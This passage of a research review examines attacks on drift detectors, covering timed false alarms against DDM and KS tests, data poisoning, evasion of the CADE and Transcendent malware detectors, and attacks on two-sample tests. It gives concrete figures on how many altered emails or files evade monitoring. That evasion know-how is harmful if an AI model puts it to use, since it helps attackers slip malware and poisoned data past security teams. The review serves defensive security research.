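The number of errors needed to trigger DDM grows roughly with the square root of the length of its stable history. After 10,000 emails at a 5% error rate, 46 consecutive errors cause an alarm, while after 100 emails at the same rate, five are enough. DDM starts counting again after an alarm, so an attacker can cause the next one with far fewer errors.

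A short window offers some protection against scattered errors. Khan and Sadaoui describe how FHDDM compares the error rate in a sliding window with the lowest rate so far and declares drift if the difference exceeds a bound that depends on the window length. With a window of 100 and a tolerance of one in a million, the bound is 26 percentage points. If the lowest rate was 2%, the attacker needs about 25 errors in a row. An attacker with a steady 10% share would raise the expected rate to only 14.5%, about half the level required.

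### Timing an attack on a KS test

A two-sample test compares inputs, so the attacker has to change the contents of a window instead of the model's error rate. With 1,000 emails in each window, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the KS gap exceeds 0.061. Random variation alone produces an average gap of about 0.87 × √(2/1,000), or 0.039, so the attacker only has to add the remaining 0.022.

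Suppose the attacker already sends some emails in every window and can change their length. If the current window happens to contain too many short emails, the attacker can switch 22 emails, about 2% of the window, from longer than any legitimate one to shorter than any legitimate one. This raises the gap by 0.022, which is enough to reach the threshold. If the window happens to contain too many long emails, the attacker can switch emails from short to long instead.

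An attacker who can't see the statistic has to rely on luck or switch more emails. Switching a fixed number of emails in one direction leaves the statistic a distance d below the threshold. The chance that random variation covers this distance is about exp(−n × d²) for windows of n emails each. With 22 switched emails, the chance is about 22%. The attacker would have to switch about 46 emails to cause an alarm four times out of five, so seeing the statistic roughly halves the number of emails needed.

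An attacker who waits for the right moment needs even fewer emails. In about one in ten comparisons between independent pairs of windows, chance alone produces a gap of 0.055 or more, and the attacker then needs at most seven emails, less than 1% of the window.

These numbers assume that the attacker changes emails already in the stream. Adding new emails instead pushes legitimate ones out of the window, some of which were already short. If the widest gap is at the median length of the legitimate emails, the attacker needs about 44 new short emails to have the same effect as switching 22 existing ones.

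Few spammers could compute the gap, because they don't see the company's legitimate mail. An insider could, and so could a competitor analysing the same stream, as in Korycki and Krawczyk's example, if it also knew its rival's reference data and settings. If the operator tests daily and corrects for a year of tests, the critical gap rises to about 0.098, and the attacker has to switch 59 emails in a typical window instead of 22.

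### Single samples and invented concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk studied false drift and poisoning more broadly in a 2020 preprint, which a journal published in 2023. They distinguish two kinds of attack by whether the injected samples form a pattern.

In instance-based poisoning, the attacker injects individual corrupted samples, such as real emails with the wrong label or altered features. This suits an attacker who is still learning about the stream, and samples from several sources may be harder to notice than one large batch. Injecting samples from the old concept can delay adaptation to a real change, because the detector then underestimates the change. The attacker can also exaggerate adaptation by adding noise that the classifier fits too closely, which makes the classifier perform worse on new data.

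In concept-based poisoning, the injected samples resemble one another and follow a consistent rule. For example, an attacker might invent a category of emails with its own wording and labels. Outlier filters are less useful against this attack because each sample has many similar neighbours, but the attacker must know the real data well. During a stable period, the system may adapt to the invented concept and lose accuracy on real data. During a genuine drift, the invented concept can interfere with learning the new one and misdirect the classifier. The attacker can also reinforce the old concept so strongly that the system doesn't adapt, which hides the drift.

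Korycki and Krawczyk state that instance-based attacks do not cause false alarms. The DDM example contradicts this, since 14 separate mislabelled samples are enough to cause one, even if they have nothing else in common. The statement is more plausible if the mislabelled samples arrive at a steady rate from the start, because DDM then includes them in its lowest recorded error rate and treats them as normal.

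### A detector that learns the stream

Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors measure how much the data differ without examining what the new samples contain. Their alternative, RRBM-DD, uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress samples and reconstruct them. It has one layer for the features, a hidden layer for the compressed version and one for the class label.

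The detector processes the stream in mini-batches of 25 to 100 samples. For each sample it computes the reconstruction error

R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²),

where x and y are the true features and label, and x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed ones. It averages R over the mini-batch and fits a straight line to the recent averages to obtain their trend. A Granger causality test then checks whether the trend up to one mini-batch helps to predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the detector raises an alarm.

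The network keeps learning, so poisoned samples could train it to treat the attack as normal. RRBM-DD has two protections. The first, robust gradient descent, limits how much extreme losses can influence each update. A sample with a flipped label tends to have a large loss because its features match a different class, so it changes the network less than it otherwise would.

The second protection adds a noise model and a gate for each input neuron. When the noise model classifies a value as corrupted, the gate closes and the network doesn't learn from that value. Korycki and Krawczyk expect this protection to help against invented concepts because the noise model can describe a whole distribution of corrupted samples.

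Both protections have to distinguish an attack from a real change, but the first mini-batch after a real change also contains unfamiliar samples with large errors. The detector can adapt to real drift only if the new data continue long enough to overcome the protections, and an attacker with enough samples could overcome them the same way.

### Results on 12 streams

The experiments used six artificial streams of 1 to 3 million samples and six real ones of 2.3 to 9.6 million. The real data included botnet traffic, network intrusions, particle physics and protein structures. Korycki and Krawczyk compared RRBM-DD with EDDM, FHDDM and three other detectors:

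- RDDM, a version of DDM that discards old samples;
- ECDD, which gives recent errors more weight in its average;
- WSTD, which applies a rank test to the results in an older and a newer window.

All of these monitor the classifier's errors, so the study did not test KS or MMD detectors that compare inputs. Every detector worked with the same type of classifier, a decision tree that learns from the stream.

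For the instance-based attack, the researchers changed the labels of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the samples, choosing both the samples and their new classes at random. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 artificial concepts of 250 samples each. They repeated both attacks with only 5% to 30% of the samples labeled.

Their measure, Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR), compares the classifier's accuracy on clean data, M₀, with its accuracy at attack level l, Mₗ:

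RLRₗ = (M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀.

Each stream's score is the average over the five levels. A low score is good by this definition, but in the published tables the highest score counts as the best, so those scores are probably the share of clean accuracy that remained. The table below averages the published scores over the 12 streams, and higher scores mean greater robustness.

| Detector | Flipped labels, all samples labelled | Invented concepts, all samples labelled | Flipped labels, few samples labelled | Invented concepts, few samples labelled |
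|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| ECDD | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| FHDDM | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| RDDM | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| WSTD | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| RRBM-DD | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

RRBM-DD had the highest score on every stream in all four settings. Its advantage was larger against invented concepts than against flipped labels, and its score fell less than most of the others' did when labels were scarce. On the protein data with few labels and invented concepts, it scored 0.48, while the others scored between 0.07 and 0.13.

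The researchers also removed the protections to find out which one helped, averaging the scores over full and sparse labelling. Against flipped labels, the basic network scored 0.58. Robust gradient descent alone raised this to 0.71, the noise model alone to 0.65, and both together to 0.76. Against invented concepts, the basic network scored 0.35, which rose to 0.48 with robust gradient descent, 0.60 with the noise model, and 0.70 with both. The basic network did about as well as the older detectors, so the improvement came mainly from the protections.

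### How far the scores can be trusted

The scores have other problems besides the direction of the scale. The published formula gives each of the five levels a weight of one fifth and then divides the sum by five again, so no score could exceed 0.2, yet every average in the table is higher. The average ranks don't match the scores either. Under concept-based attacks with full labels, FHDDM has a better average rank than RDDM, although RDDM scored higher on 10 of the 12 streams.

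The size of the effect is also hard to explain. A hundred concepts of 250 samples each make 25,000 samples, about 0.26% of the 9.6 million in the protein stream, but the older detectors scored only 0.17 to 0.26 on it. If that is the share of accuracy that remained, the classifier was right at most 26% of the time, when guessing between the two classes would be right half the time. Korycki and Krawczyk report accuracy worse than guessing and suggest that the injected data took over the classifier's updates. A burst of 250 samples could do that briefly, but to score this low, the classifier would have to stay wrong for most of a stream that was more than 99% clean.

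RRBM-DD consistently led in accuracy across streams, which is better evidence than the exact scores. But Korycki and Krawczyk did not report how many false alarms each attack caused or how long each detector took to find genuine drift. A classifier can lose accuracy by learning from poisoned samples even if no alarm goes off, so the results don't isolate the effect of false drift.

### Attackers who do not adapt

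Neither simulated attack used the detector's state to time its samples or chose samples that would keep the reconstruction error low. One flipped labels at random, which is close to ordinary annotation error, and the other used invented concepts produced by software that generates artificial data streams. Korycki and Krawczyk claim that the results show resistance to a malicious party with crafted attacks, but the experiments support only resistance to these two attacks.

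An attacker who knew how RRBM-DD works could introduce a new concept gradually. The first samples would differ only slightly from legitimate ones, so that the network learns from them before more extreme samples arrive. Kloft and Laskov's attacker moved a simpler baseline in this way. The attacker could also maintain an invented concept for many thousands of samples instead of 250. Whether RRBM-DD would withstand either attack is unknown.

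Nobody appears to have replicated the study or published an attack designed against RRBM-DD. The closest later test is *Online AutoML* (2026), which poisoned data from networks of connected devices and checked whether EDDM's alarms coincided with poisoned samples. None did when the attack flipped labels. When the attack added noise at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample in an undefended model, and one of two in a model with adversarial training. The attack may still have contributed to the other alarms, because EDDM reacts to the spacing of many errors. Poisoned samples can bring it close to an alarm that a clean sample then sets off.

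## What happened when researchers attacked the drift detectors used with malware classifiers?

In three malware studies from 2026, the attackers design their changes with some knowledge of the target, unlike the simulated attackers of Korycki and Krawczyk. In two of the studies, the attacker must get past a drift monitor as well as a classifier, while in the third the attacker targets a classifier that adapts to drift every month.

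### Why researchers test on malware

Software changes constantly, and malware developers have a strong reason to change theirs faster. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner detects them. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) uses a collection of Windows malware from 2024 in which 27% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

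Malware classifiers go out of date quickly. In *Transcending Transcend*, an Android malware classifier became worse than random guessing less than a year after training. The researchers attribute most of the decline to changes in the malware, because harmless apps drifted at a fairly steady rate.

Malware also suits experiments because large, dated collections exist. BODMAS, a set of Windows programs, records when each program first appeared, so researchers can train a classifier on one period and test it on a later one. AndroZoo serves the same purpose for Android apps.

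Analysts can label only some of the new files, so a drift detector often selects which ones they see. A malicious file that fools the classifier may still reach an analyst if the detector flags it as unusual.

### How CADE and Transcendent score a file

CADE and Transcendent are two detectors that make this choice. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, trained an autoencoder to place files from the same class close together and files from different classes far apart. The detector works in the resulting space:

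1. It averages the positions of each class's training files to find the class centre.
2. It measures how far a new file lies from each centre.
3. For each class, it subtracts the median distance of the training files and divides the size of the difference by a measure of their spread.
4. It takes the smallest result over all classes as the file's drift score.

Suppose the harmless training files have a median distance of 2 from their centre and a spread of 0.5. A new file at a distance of 5 scores (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6 for that class. If its score for malware is 8, its drift score is 6, well above the usual cut-off of 3.5.

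Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE with the security company Blue Hexagon, without an attacker. They trained it on 10 malware families, and it detected 153 of 160 families it had not seen before. The researchers left attacks on CADE to future work.

Transcendent, the detector introduced in *Transcending Transcend*, scores each new file with conformal p-values. The p-value for a class is the share of that class's training files that are at least as dissimilar to the class as the new file is. The file's credibility is its p-value for the predicted class, and its confidence is 1 minus its highest p-value for any other class. If a file predicted to be harmless has p-values of 0.32 for harmless files and 0.08 for malware, its credibility is 0.32 and its confidence is 0.92. One version of the detector multiplies the two, which gives 0.29 here, and treats the files with the lowest products as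 the most drifted.

This detector also worked well without an attacker. Two of the three versions in *Transcending Transcend* kept the classifier's F1 score above 0.8 for two years on the files they accepted. The classifier would have misclassified every file they rejected.

Neither detector compares windows, so a file gets the same score however many legitimate files arrive with it, and the detector doesn't have to wait for a window to fill. However, scores for individual files don't reflect a change in proportions. If a known malware family grows from 1% to 20% of the stream, a two-window test can detect the increase, but CADE still scores each file as familiar.

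When analysts inspect a fixed number of files, the other files in the stream can affect whether a particular file is inspected, because they can change its place in the ranking even though they don't change its score.

### Getting past the classifier and the detector

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested both detectors in August 2026, in the study described earlier. For BODMAS, they trained their models on files up to September 2019, and the new stream was 2,494 malicious and 3,718 harmless files from November 2019. For AndroZoo, they trained on apps from 2019, and the new stream was 406 malicious and 3,697 harmless apps from February 2020. Analysts who inspect the 500 most drifted files therefore see about 8% of the BODMAS stream and 12% of the AndroZoo stream.

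The attacker uses 10% of the training data to build a substitute model, which is either an ordinary neural-network classifier or an autoencoder like CADE's. The attacker then uses this model to compute a single change to apply to all malicious files. A change computed with the classifier makes malware look harmless to a classifier, while one computed with the autoencoder moves malware towards the centre of the harmless class.

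Larger changes generally fooled the classifier more often. The table shows the percentage of malicious BODMAS files that the classifier labelled harmless, averaged over 30 runs. The limit applies to each feature the attacker can change, scaled so that its values in the training data run from 0 to 1.

| Limit on the change | Substitute classifier | Larger substitute autoencoder | Smaller substitute autoencoder |
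|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 92.5 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 95.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 95.6 |

On AndroZoo, attacks succeeded about 72% of the time when the attacker changed up to 50 features, and 95% to 99% of the time with up to 500.

When the file also had to stay out of CADE's top 500, however, making the changes larger beyond a certain size lowered the combined success rate. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that very large feature values form patterns absent from the training data of CADE's autoencoder, so it places the altered files far from the harmless centre. The classifier then labels the file harmless while CADE sends it to an analyst.

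The decline was faster for changes computed from a substitute classifier. These changes are chosen to make a classifier as certain as possible that a file is harmless, even if they move it far from ordinary harmless files. Changes computed from a substitute autoencoder take into account the file's distance from the centre of the harmless class.

On AndroZoo, the choice of features to change can matter as much as the number changed. With two of the substitutes, the combined success rate fell when the attacker changed 100 features instead of 50, choosing from the same 200. It could rise again when the attacker changed 200 features chosen from 1,000, because the larger pool included more useful ones.

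Yang, Lie and Papernot publish the combined rates only as graphs, but the pattern shows why an attacker would test malware against a substitute detector as well as a classifier. An attacker who tests only against a classifier may choose a change so large that the drift detector sends some files to analysts. Results from the substitute can help the attacker choose a more moderate change.

CADE's scoring rule may help such an attacker. CADE takes the smallest score over all classes, so a file doesn't have to resemble the class that the classifier assigned to it. If a small change fools the classifier but leaves the file close to the malware centre, CADE treats the file as an ordinary member of the malware class and doesn't select it. CADE also reports the nearest class, so an operator could look for files where that class differs from the classifier's label. Yang, Lie and Papernot don't test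 this.

Their experiment also uses CADE in a way that its developers, Yang, Guo and colleagues, tested in only one experiment. CADE is mainly meant to find new malware families, but here it has to treat all malware as one class and all harmless software as another. In the developers' experiment, retraining an outdated classifier with 150 files selected by CADE raised its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.76 for files selected by Transcend, the predecessor of Transcendent. That result shows that CADE can select useful files, but not how it behaves when somebody designs files to avoid selection.

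### Why Transcendent reacts differently

Large changes computed from a substitute classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. The version of Transcendent that Yang, Lie and Papernot tested measures a file's distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, and the farther a file is on the harmless side, the more typical of the harmless class it looks.

Suppose files lie on a line, with the boundary between malicious and harmless at 0, the harmless centre at 10, and nearly all harmless training files between 8 and 12. An altered malicious file lands at 25. CADE rates it as highly unusual because it is 15 units from the centre. Transcendent gives it a credibility of 1 because it is further on the harmless side than any training file. Its confidence is close to 1 because it is also further from the malicious side than any malicious training file. Transcendent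 therefore ranks the file among the least drifted in the stream, even though it resembles nothing in the training data.

The weakness comes from the choice of measure. *Transcending Transcend* lists several measures of dissimilarity that the method accepts. One of them, the distance from a class centre, would probably have produced results closer to CADE's. The researchers recommend choosing a measure to suit the classifier, but they tested the measures on ordinary drift. A measure that predicts the classifier's mistakes well under those conditions can still be easy for an attacker to exploit.

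Transcendent can also use the last hidden layer of the malware classifier instead of an autoencoder's space. This may save work, but on BODMAS it made the detector much easier to evade. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute the difference to the autoencoder's training, which, unlike the classifier's, deliberately separates harmless and malicious files. The choice of substitute also mattered less.

### When more poison works less well

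In the poisoning experiments, the attacker hides the same computed change in harmless files. A model trained on these files may learn to treat the change as a sign of harmless software, and malware that carries it can then pass as harmless.

This worked with few files against the classifier alone. On BODMAS, 100 poisoned files led the retrained classifier to accept 87% to 100% of the marked malware, depending on the substitute. With 1,000 files, the range was 91% to 100%. If the defender balances the two classes, 100 files make up about 0.3% of the training set.

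When the attack targeted the classifier and CADE together, adding more poisoned files could lower its success rate. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the second task of CADE's autoencoder, reconstructing each file from its position, which requires different files to have different positions. Space near the centre of the harmless files is limited, so when many marked files arrive, the autoencoder learns to place files with the mark further out, including marked malware.

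Their measurements only partly support this explanation. For each setting, they report how unusual marked malware looks relative to the harmless class. The table compares the scores for 100 and 1,000 poisoned files on BODMAS, where a higher score means more unusual.

| Defender's autoencoder | Attacker's substitute | 100 poisoned files | 1,000 poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Classifier | 705 | 724 |
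| Smaller | Larger autoencoder | 386 | 635 |
| Smaller | Smaller autoencoder | 504 | 1,016 |
| Larger | Classifier | 2.49 | 1.85 |
| Larger | Larger autoencoder | 3.66 | 1.88 |
| Larger | Smaller autoencoder | 15.2 | 14.6 |

The scores rise clearly when the defender's autoencoder is small and the attacker's substitute is also an autoencoder, which pushes the poisoned files towards the crowded centre. With the larger autoencoder, which describes each file with 128 numbers instead of 8, the scores fall, by anything from a little to about half. On AndroZoo, which has many more features, they rise even with the larger autoencoder. These results are consistent with crowding. A run in which the autoencoder didn't have to reconstruct files would test that explanation more directly, but the paper reports none.

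This effect isn't a reliable defence, because it depends on the autoencoder's size and the attacker can avoid it by sending fewer files. In practice, the attacker's files would be harder to get into the training set than in the experiments, because naturally drifting files could be selected instead.

### Trying to keep the classifier's outputs steady

Two-window monitors often watch a classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (April 2026), Acharya and Zhang asked whether malware can fool a classifier without shifting its outputs enough to alert such a monitor. They used the BODMAS malware dataset and a neural network with more than 95% accuracy.

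The attacker has full access to the network and tries to get malicious files labelled harmless. Some versions of the attack penalize differences between the altered files and the originals. The researchers tried three penalties: the straight-line distance between the original and altered features, the KL divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another), and MMD.

They measured drift by comparing the malware probabilities that the network gave to the original files with those it gave to the altered files. They used six measures, including the KS gap, MMD and the population stability index. The penalties act on the features, so they only indirectly control the outputs that the monitors measure.

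When changes were tightly limited, three of the six versions of one attack went undetected: those with no penalty, the KL penalty and the distance penalty. The distance penalty reduced the KS gap from 0.018 to 0.012. By the usual formula, a KS test at the 5% level would need about 11,000 files per window to detect a gap of 0.018 and about 25,000 to detect one of 0.012. All three versions with an MMD penalty were detected. Two of them produced a KS gap of 0.087, which the test would detect with about 500 files per window.

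However, the undetected versions achieved little. The network labelled only about 3% of the altered malware harmless, and it would probably have missed many of these files anyway. Acharya and Zhang don't report how much unaltered malware the network missed, but when the limit was raised tenfold, the success rate for the attack without a penalty stayed at 3.1%. If the attack had caused most of the misses, raising the limit should have produced more of them.

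Larger changes fooled the network much more often but also shifted its outputs. The next table gives results for a selection of limits.

| Penalty | Limit on the change | Malware labelled harmless | Average stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.175 |
| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| KL | 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Distance | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.090 |
| MMD | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.299 |
| MMD | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.333 |

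The MMD penalty gave the best trade-off at high success rates. It let 95% of the malware through with a smaller shift than the attack without a penalty produced when it let 72% through. Acharya and Zhang conclude that the MMD versions were more detectable, but this is true only for the very small changes. An index of 0.33 would still cause an alarm at the usual threshold of 0.2. Among the settings they list, the highest success rate with an average index of 0.2 or less was about 20%.

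These figures overstate how well the monitor would work in practice, because both sides of the comparison contain only malware, and an operator can't set that up without already knowing which files are malicious. A production window also contains harmless files and unaltered malware. If altered malware makes up only 5% of the window, a KS test on windows of 1,000 files could miss even the attack with a 72% success rate.

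The study also assumes that the attacker has full access to a company's classifier, which few attackers have. Acharya and Zhang changed the numbers that describe each file without the limits that Yang, Lie and Papernot set to keep programs working. The study therefore measures how sensitive the classifier and the monitor are, but gives little evidence of how often real malware would get past both.

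### Attacking a classifier that adapts every month

In April 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether regular adaptation can protect a classifier without a drift alarm. They used AdvDA, a malware detector designed for drift. It learns from older labelled files and a small number of newer ones, and it tries to represent both groups in the same way so that what it learned from the older files still applies. AdvDA has no drift alarm to evade, so the results concern adaptation rather than drift detection.

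The researchers trained AdvDA on malware from March to May 2024 together with 500 files from a later month, and tested it on the month after that. They repeated this for five months. To compare defences fairly, they attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector recognised before the attack, which left 54 to 541 files per test.

The researchers used two attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) has full access to the model and makes a small change to every number in the model's input, though the result may not correspond to a working program. MalGuise changes the program itself while preserving what it does, and it needs only the detector's scores. Without a defence, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise succeeded in 12.9% of cases.

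The MalGuise figure isn't clear evidence that adaptation helps. As a check, Li and colleagues ran the same attack on MalConv, a classifier without drift adaptation, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. But MalConv reads a program's raw bytes, whereas AdvDA turns the program into an image and uses a network first trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers think this network largely ignores small local changes. An image-based classifier without adaptation might have resisted the attack just as well.

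The defences retrained AdvDA on altered malware. The table shows five of the nine versions. The PGD column is for the stronger of two attack strengths, and all percentages are averages over the five months and three false-positive-rate settings.

| Altered training data | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
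| Weak PGD, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Strong PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 |

Training against one attack gave no reliable protection from the other. Even within PGD, training on weak changes reduced the weak attack's success rate to 3.2% but left the detector vulnerable to the strong one. Defenders therefore have to anticipate both the kind of attack and its strength.

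The lowest MalGuise success rate is also misleading. The version that achieved it missed 69% of unaltered malware, so most attackers wouldn't need to alter anything. Li and colleagues recommend using altered versions of new malware only, which reduced MalGuise's success to 5.1% with almost no loss in ordinary detection.

### What changes in a deployed system

Deployed systems receive far more files than these experiments used. Inspecting 500 files a month means about 17 a day, well below the 80 a day that an average company is estimated to handle. But 500 files is 8% of the 6,212 in the BODMAS stream. If a company received 100,000 files a month and its analysts labelled 80 a day, they would see only 2.4% of them. An altered file would then only have to stay out of the top 2.4%, rather than the top 8%, to avoid inspection. Yang, Lie and Papernot note that inspecting more files makes evasion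 harder, so their combined success rates may understate the risk to a company that receives many files.

An attacker could also exploit a ranking by filling the analysts' queue with hundreds of strange but harmless files, so that less unusual malware passes uninspected. A fixed cut-off such as CADE's 3.5 would still flag that malware, but the analysts would then have more files than they could inspect. None of the three studies tests this attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot set the score needed to enter the top 500 using only unaltered files, so the attacker's files never compete with one another or push others out.

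The studies also leave out timing. Yang, Lie and Papernot compute one change and apply it to all the malware at once, and Acharya and Zhang compare two fixed sets of files. Li and colleagues follow AdvDA for five months, but their attacker doesn't respond to each update or influence the next one. An attacker might do better by shifting the training data gradually, as Kloft and Laskov's attacker did with a simpler baseline.

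The most useful finding for an operator is that a detector that learns its own representation of the data can catch malware that fools the classifier, as CADE did when the changes to the malware were very large. Such a detector adds some protection against attackers who prepare only for the classifier. The finding is much weaker evidence of protection against attackers who prepare for both, since an attacker with a tenth of the training data could already build a substitute for either model.

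## Does drift monitoring work as a defence against adversarial inputs?

CADE and Transcendent score files one at a time. A detector that compares windows of a stream can look for patterns that no single file or image reveals. Researchers have tried using such detectors to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In experiments, these detectors reliably catch attackers who send many altered inputs close together and don't try to evade detection. They do much worse when altered inputs are rare or the attacker takes the detector into account.

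### The case for testing batches

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) present an early version of the idea in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because a classifier that had learned the training distribution would otherwise classify them correctly. A two-sample test with enough samples should then be able to distinguish the two distributions. The argument is somewhat too simple, since real classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary data, and it doesn't establish how many samples are enough.

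To find out, Grosse and colleagues ran an MMD test at the 5% level on MNIST's handwritten digits, on DREBIN (a collection of Android apps) and on MicroRNA (medical measurements of blood serum). They used four attacks:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every feature slightly.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, repeatedly picks the most effective feature to change, so it alters only a few.
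- An attack on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary, moves the input straight towards the other side.
- An attack on decision trees looks for the shortest path to a different class and changes the features that lie on it.

The table shows the number of adversarial examples with which the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions.

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
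|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | more than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | – | 50 |

Some of these detections were easy. DREBIN's features are all 0 or 1, but FGSM and the SVM attack produce values in between, which a simple check would catch without a statistical test.

Drift monitoring failed on MNIST because the attack on the decision tree changed only one of the 784 pixels on average. A decision tree looks at one feature at a time, so altering a single pixel can change the class it assigns to an image. The MMD between altered and original images was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.105 between unaltered training and test images, so the attack's effect was within ordinary variation. JSMA changed about 20 pixels and gave an MMD of 0.14, while the stronger of two FGSM settings gave 0.60.

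Grosse and colleagues also compared the altered inputs with training data from one class only. In their table, 50 samples were enough to detect every attack when they used the inputs' original class. When they used the class that the model assigned, the test missed the decision-tree attack on MNIST and on DREBIN's malware, even with 500 samples. The paper's text describes this comparison the other way round. An operator knows only the assigned class, so only the less successful version can be used in practice.

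### Single inputs and diluted batches

An attacker who needs to get only one malicious program through has no reason to send fifty. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their test as a tool for studying adversarial examples rather than a defence. The test became less likely to raise an alarm as they mixed in a larger share of ordinary inputs, especially in small batches. They show these results only as a graph, but the pattern agrees with the 1/ε² rule and with the detection rates Rabanser and colleagues later measured. Mixing two attacks could also help the attacker if one of them was hard to detect.

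They retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples so that it could catch single inputs. On MNIST, the new classifier put more than 99% of FGSM examples and 84% of JSMA examples into that class. But a classifier trained only on FGSM examples put 10% of JSMA examples there and misclassified the other 90%. The defender therefore has to anticipate the kind of attack, as with the malware detector AdvDA, whereas a batch test needs only clean data.

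### Attacks on the test itself

Grosse and colleagues note that later work had already shown their approach to be vulnerable to attacks based on optimisation, which take more computation. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same techniques work against two-sample tests in general. The attacker in that paper wants a test to accept two different sets of samples as coming from one distribution. In one example, one set contains pictures of cats and the other pictures of dogs. Changes to the dog pictures that a person can barely see make six different tests miss the difference.

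The attack targets the test criterion, which for an MMD test is the squared MMD divided by an estimate of its standard deviation. A higher criterion makes the test more likely to detect a difference.

1. The attacker computes the criterion for the two sets.
2. For every value in the second set, the attacker works out which direction of change would lower the criterion.
3. The attacker moves each value a small step in that direction, never further than a limit ε from the original. (Here ε is the size of the change, not the contamination share.)
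4. The attacker repeats this 50 times and keeps the version with the lowest criterion.

Xu and colleagues' ensemble attack minimises a weighted sum of several tests' criteria to fool them all at once. They tried it on six tests. Two used MMD, one with a standard kernel and one with a kernel learned by a neural network. Two trained a classifier to tell the sets apart, and two compared the distributions at selected points or frequencies. The table shows detection power without and with the attack. Its last column counts an alarm from any of the six tests as a detection.

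| Data | Samples | MMD, learned kernel | MMD, standard kernel | Any of the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (artificial) | 100 | 100% → 13% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 85% |
| HDGM (artificial) | 3,000 | 100% → 26% | 100% → 8% | 100% → 73% |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 5,000 | 100% → 3% | 100% → 0.2% | 100% → 42% |
| MNIST | 500 | 100% → 9% | 90% → 10% | 100% → 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% → 19% | 100% → 28% | 100% → 43% |

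Combining tests helps less than the last column suggests. Six independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, so the 21% on MNIST may be no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also derive a theoretical guarantee. If the kernel has had plenty of training data, the power under attack is at least about

Φ(√n × F − c × ε × √d × √log(√n/δ) − b),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, n the number of test samples, F the criterion for clean data, d the number of features, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and b and c constants. The guarantee weakens as the attacker's limit and the number of features grow. A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the test itself gets worse, but the experiments show that it does.

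A large enough n does not defeat every attack, although the formula, taken literally, implies that it does, because √n grows faster than the term for the attack. Suppose the new images differ from the old ones only by being brighter by exactly ε. An attacker can darken each new image by ε, after which both sets follow the same distribution and no test can separate them at any sample size. More samples should still help when the change is larger than the attacker can undo. On MNIST, the power under attack rose between 100 and 500 samples but stayed far below the power without an attack.

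The attacker in these experiments has far more control than most. They know the test's internal settings, have both sets of samples and can alter every sample in the second set. A spammer who supplies 5% of a company's mail has none of these advantages. The results are more relevant to an attacker who controls a whole source, such as a camera feed or a supplier's data file.

As a defence, Xu and colleagues trained the kernel on attacked samples. In each round they altered a small batch to lower the criterion, then adjusted the kernel to raise it again. Under attack, the trained test kept a power of 98% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, with no loss on clean data. But its power under attack was only 19% on Blob, 23% on Higgs and zero on HDGM. Even without an attack, it detected only 53% of the differences on Higgs and 61% on HDGM. The researchers suspect that it had too little training data. The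 attack in this experiment targeted seven tests at once, so an attacker who concentrated on the trained one might do better.

### USAD

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) reply that MMD is a poor choice for this purpose, because with few samples it mainly detects shifts in the average. Adversarial examples often differ from clean inputs in other ways. A classifier's internal features for them may be more or less spread out, and random noise added to the input may change those features more.

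USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection) measures both effects in the features that the classifier computes just before its decision. Its variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spreads of the two windows, where a window's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its inputs. If the average similarity is 0.6 between pairs of clean images and 0.5 between pairs of new images, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and the variance discrepancy is 0.01.

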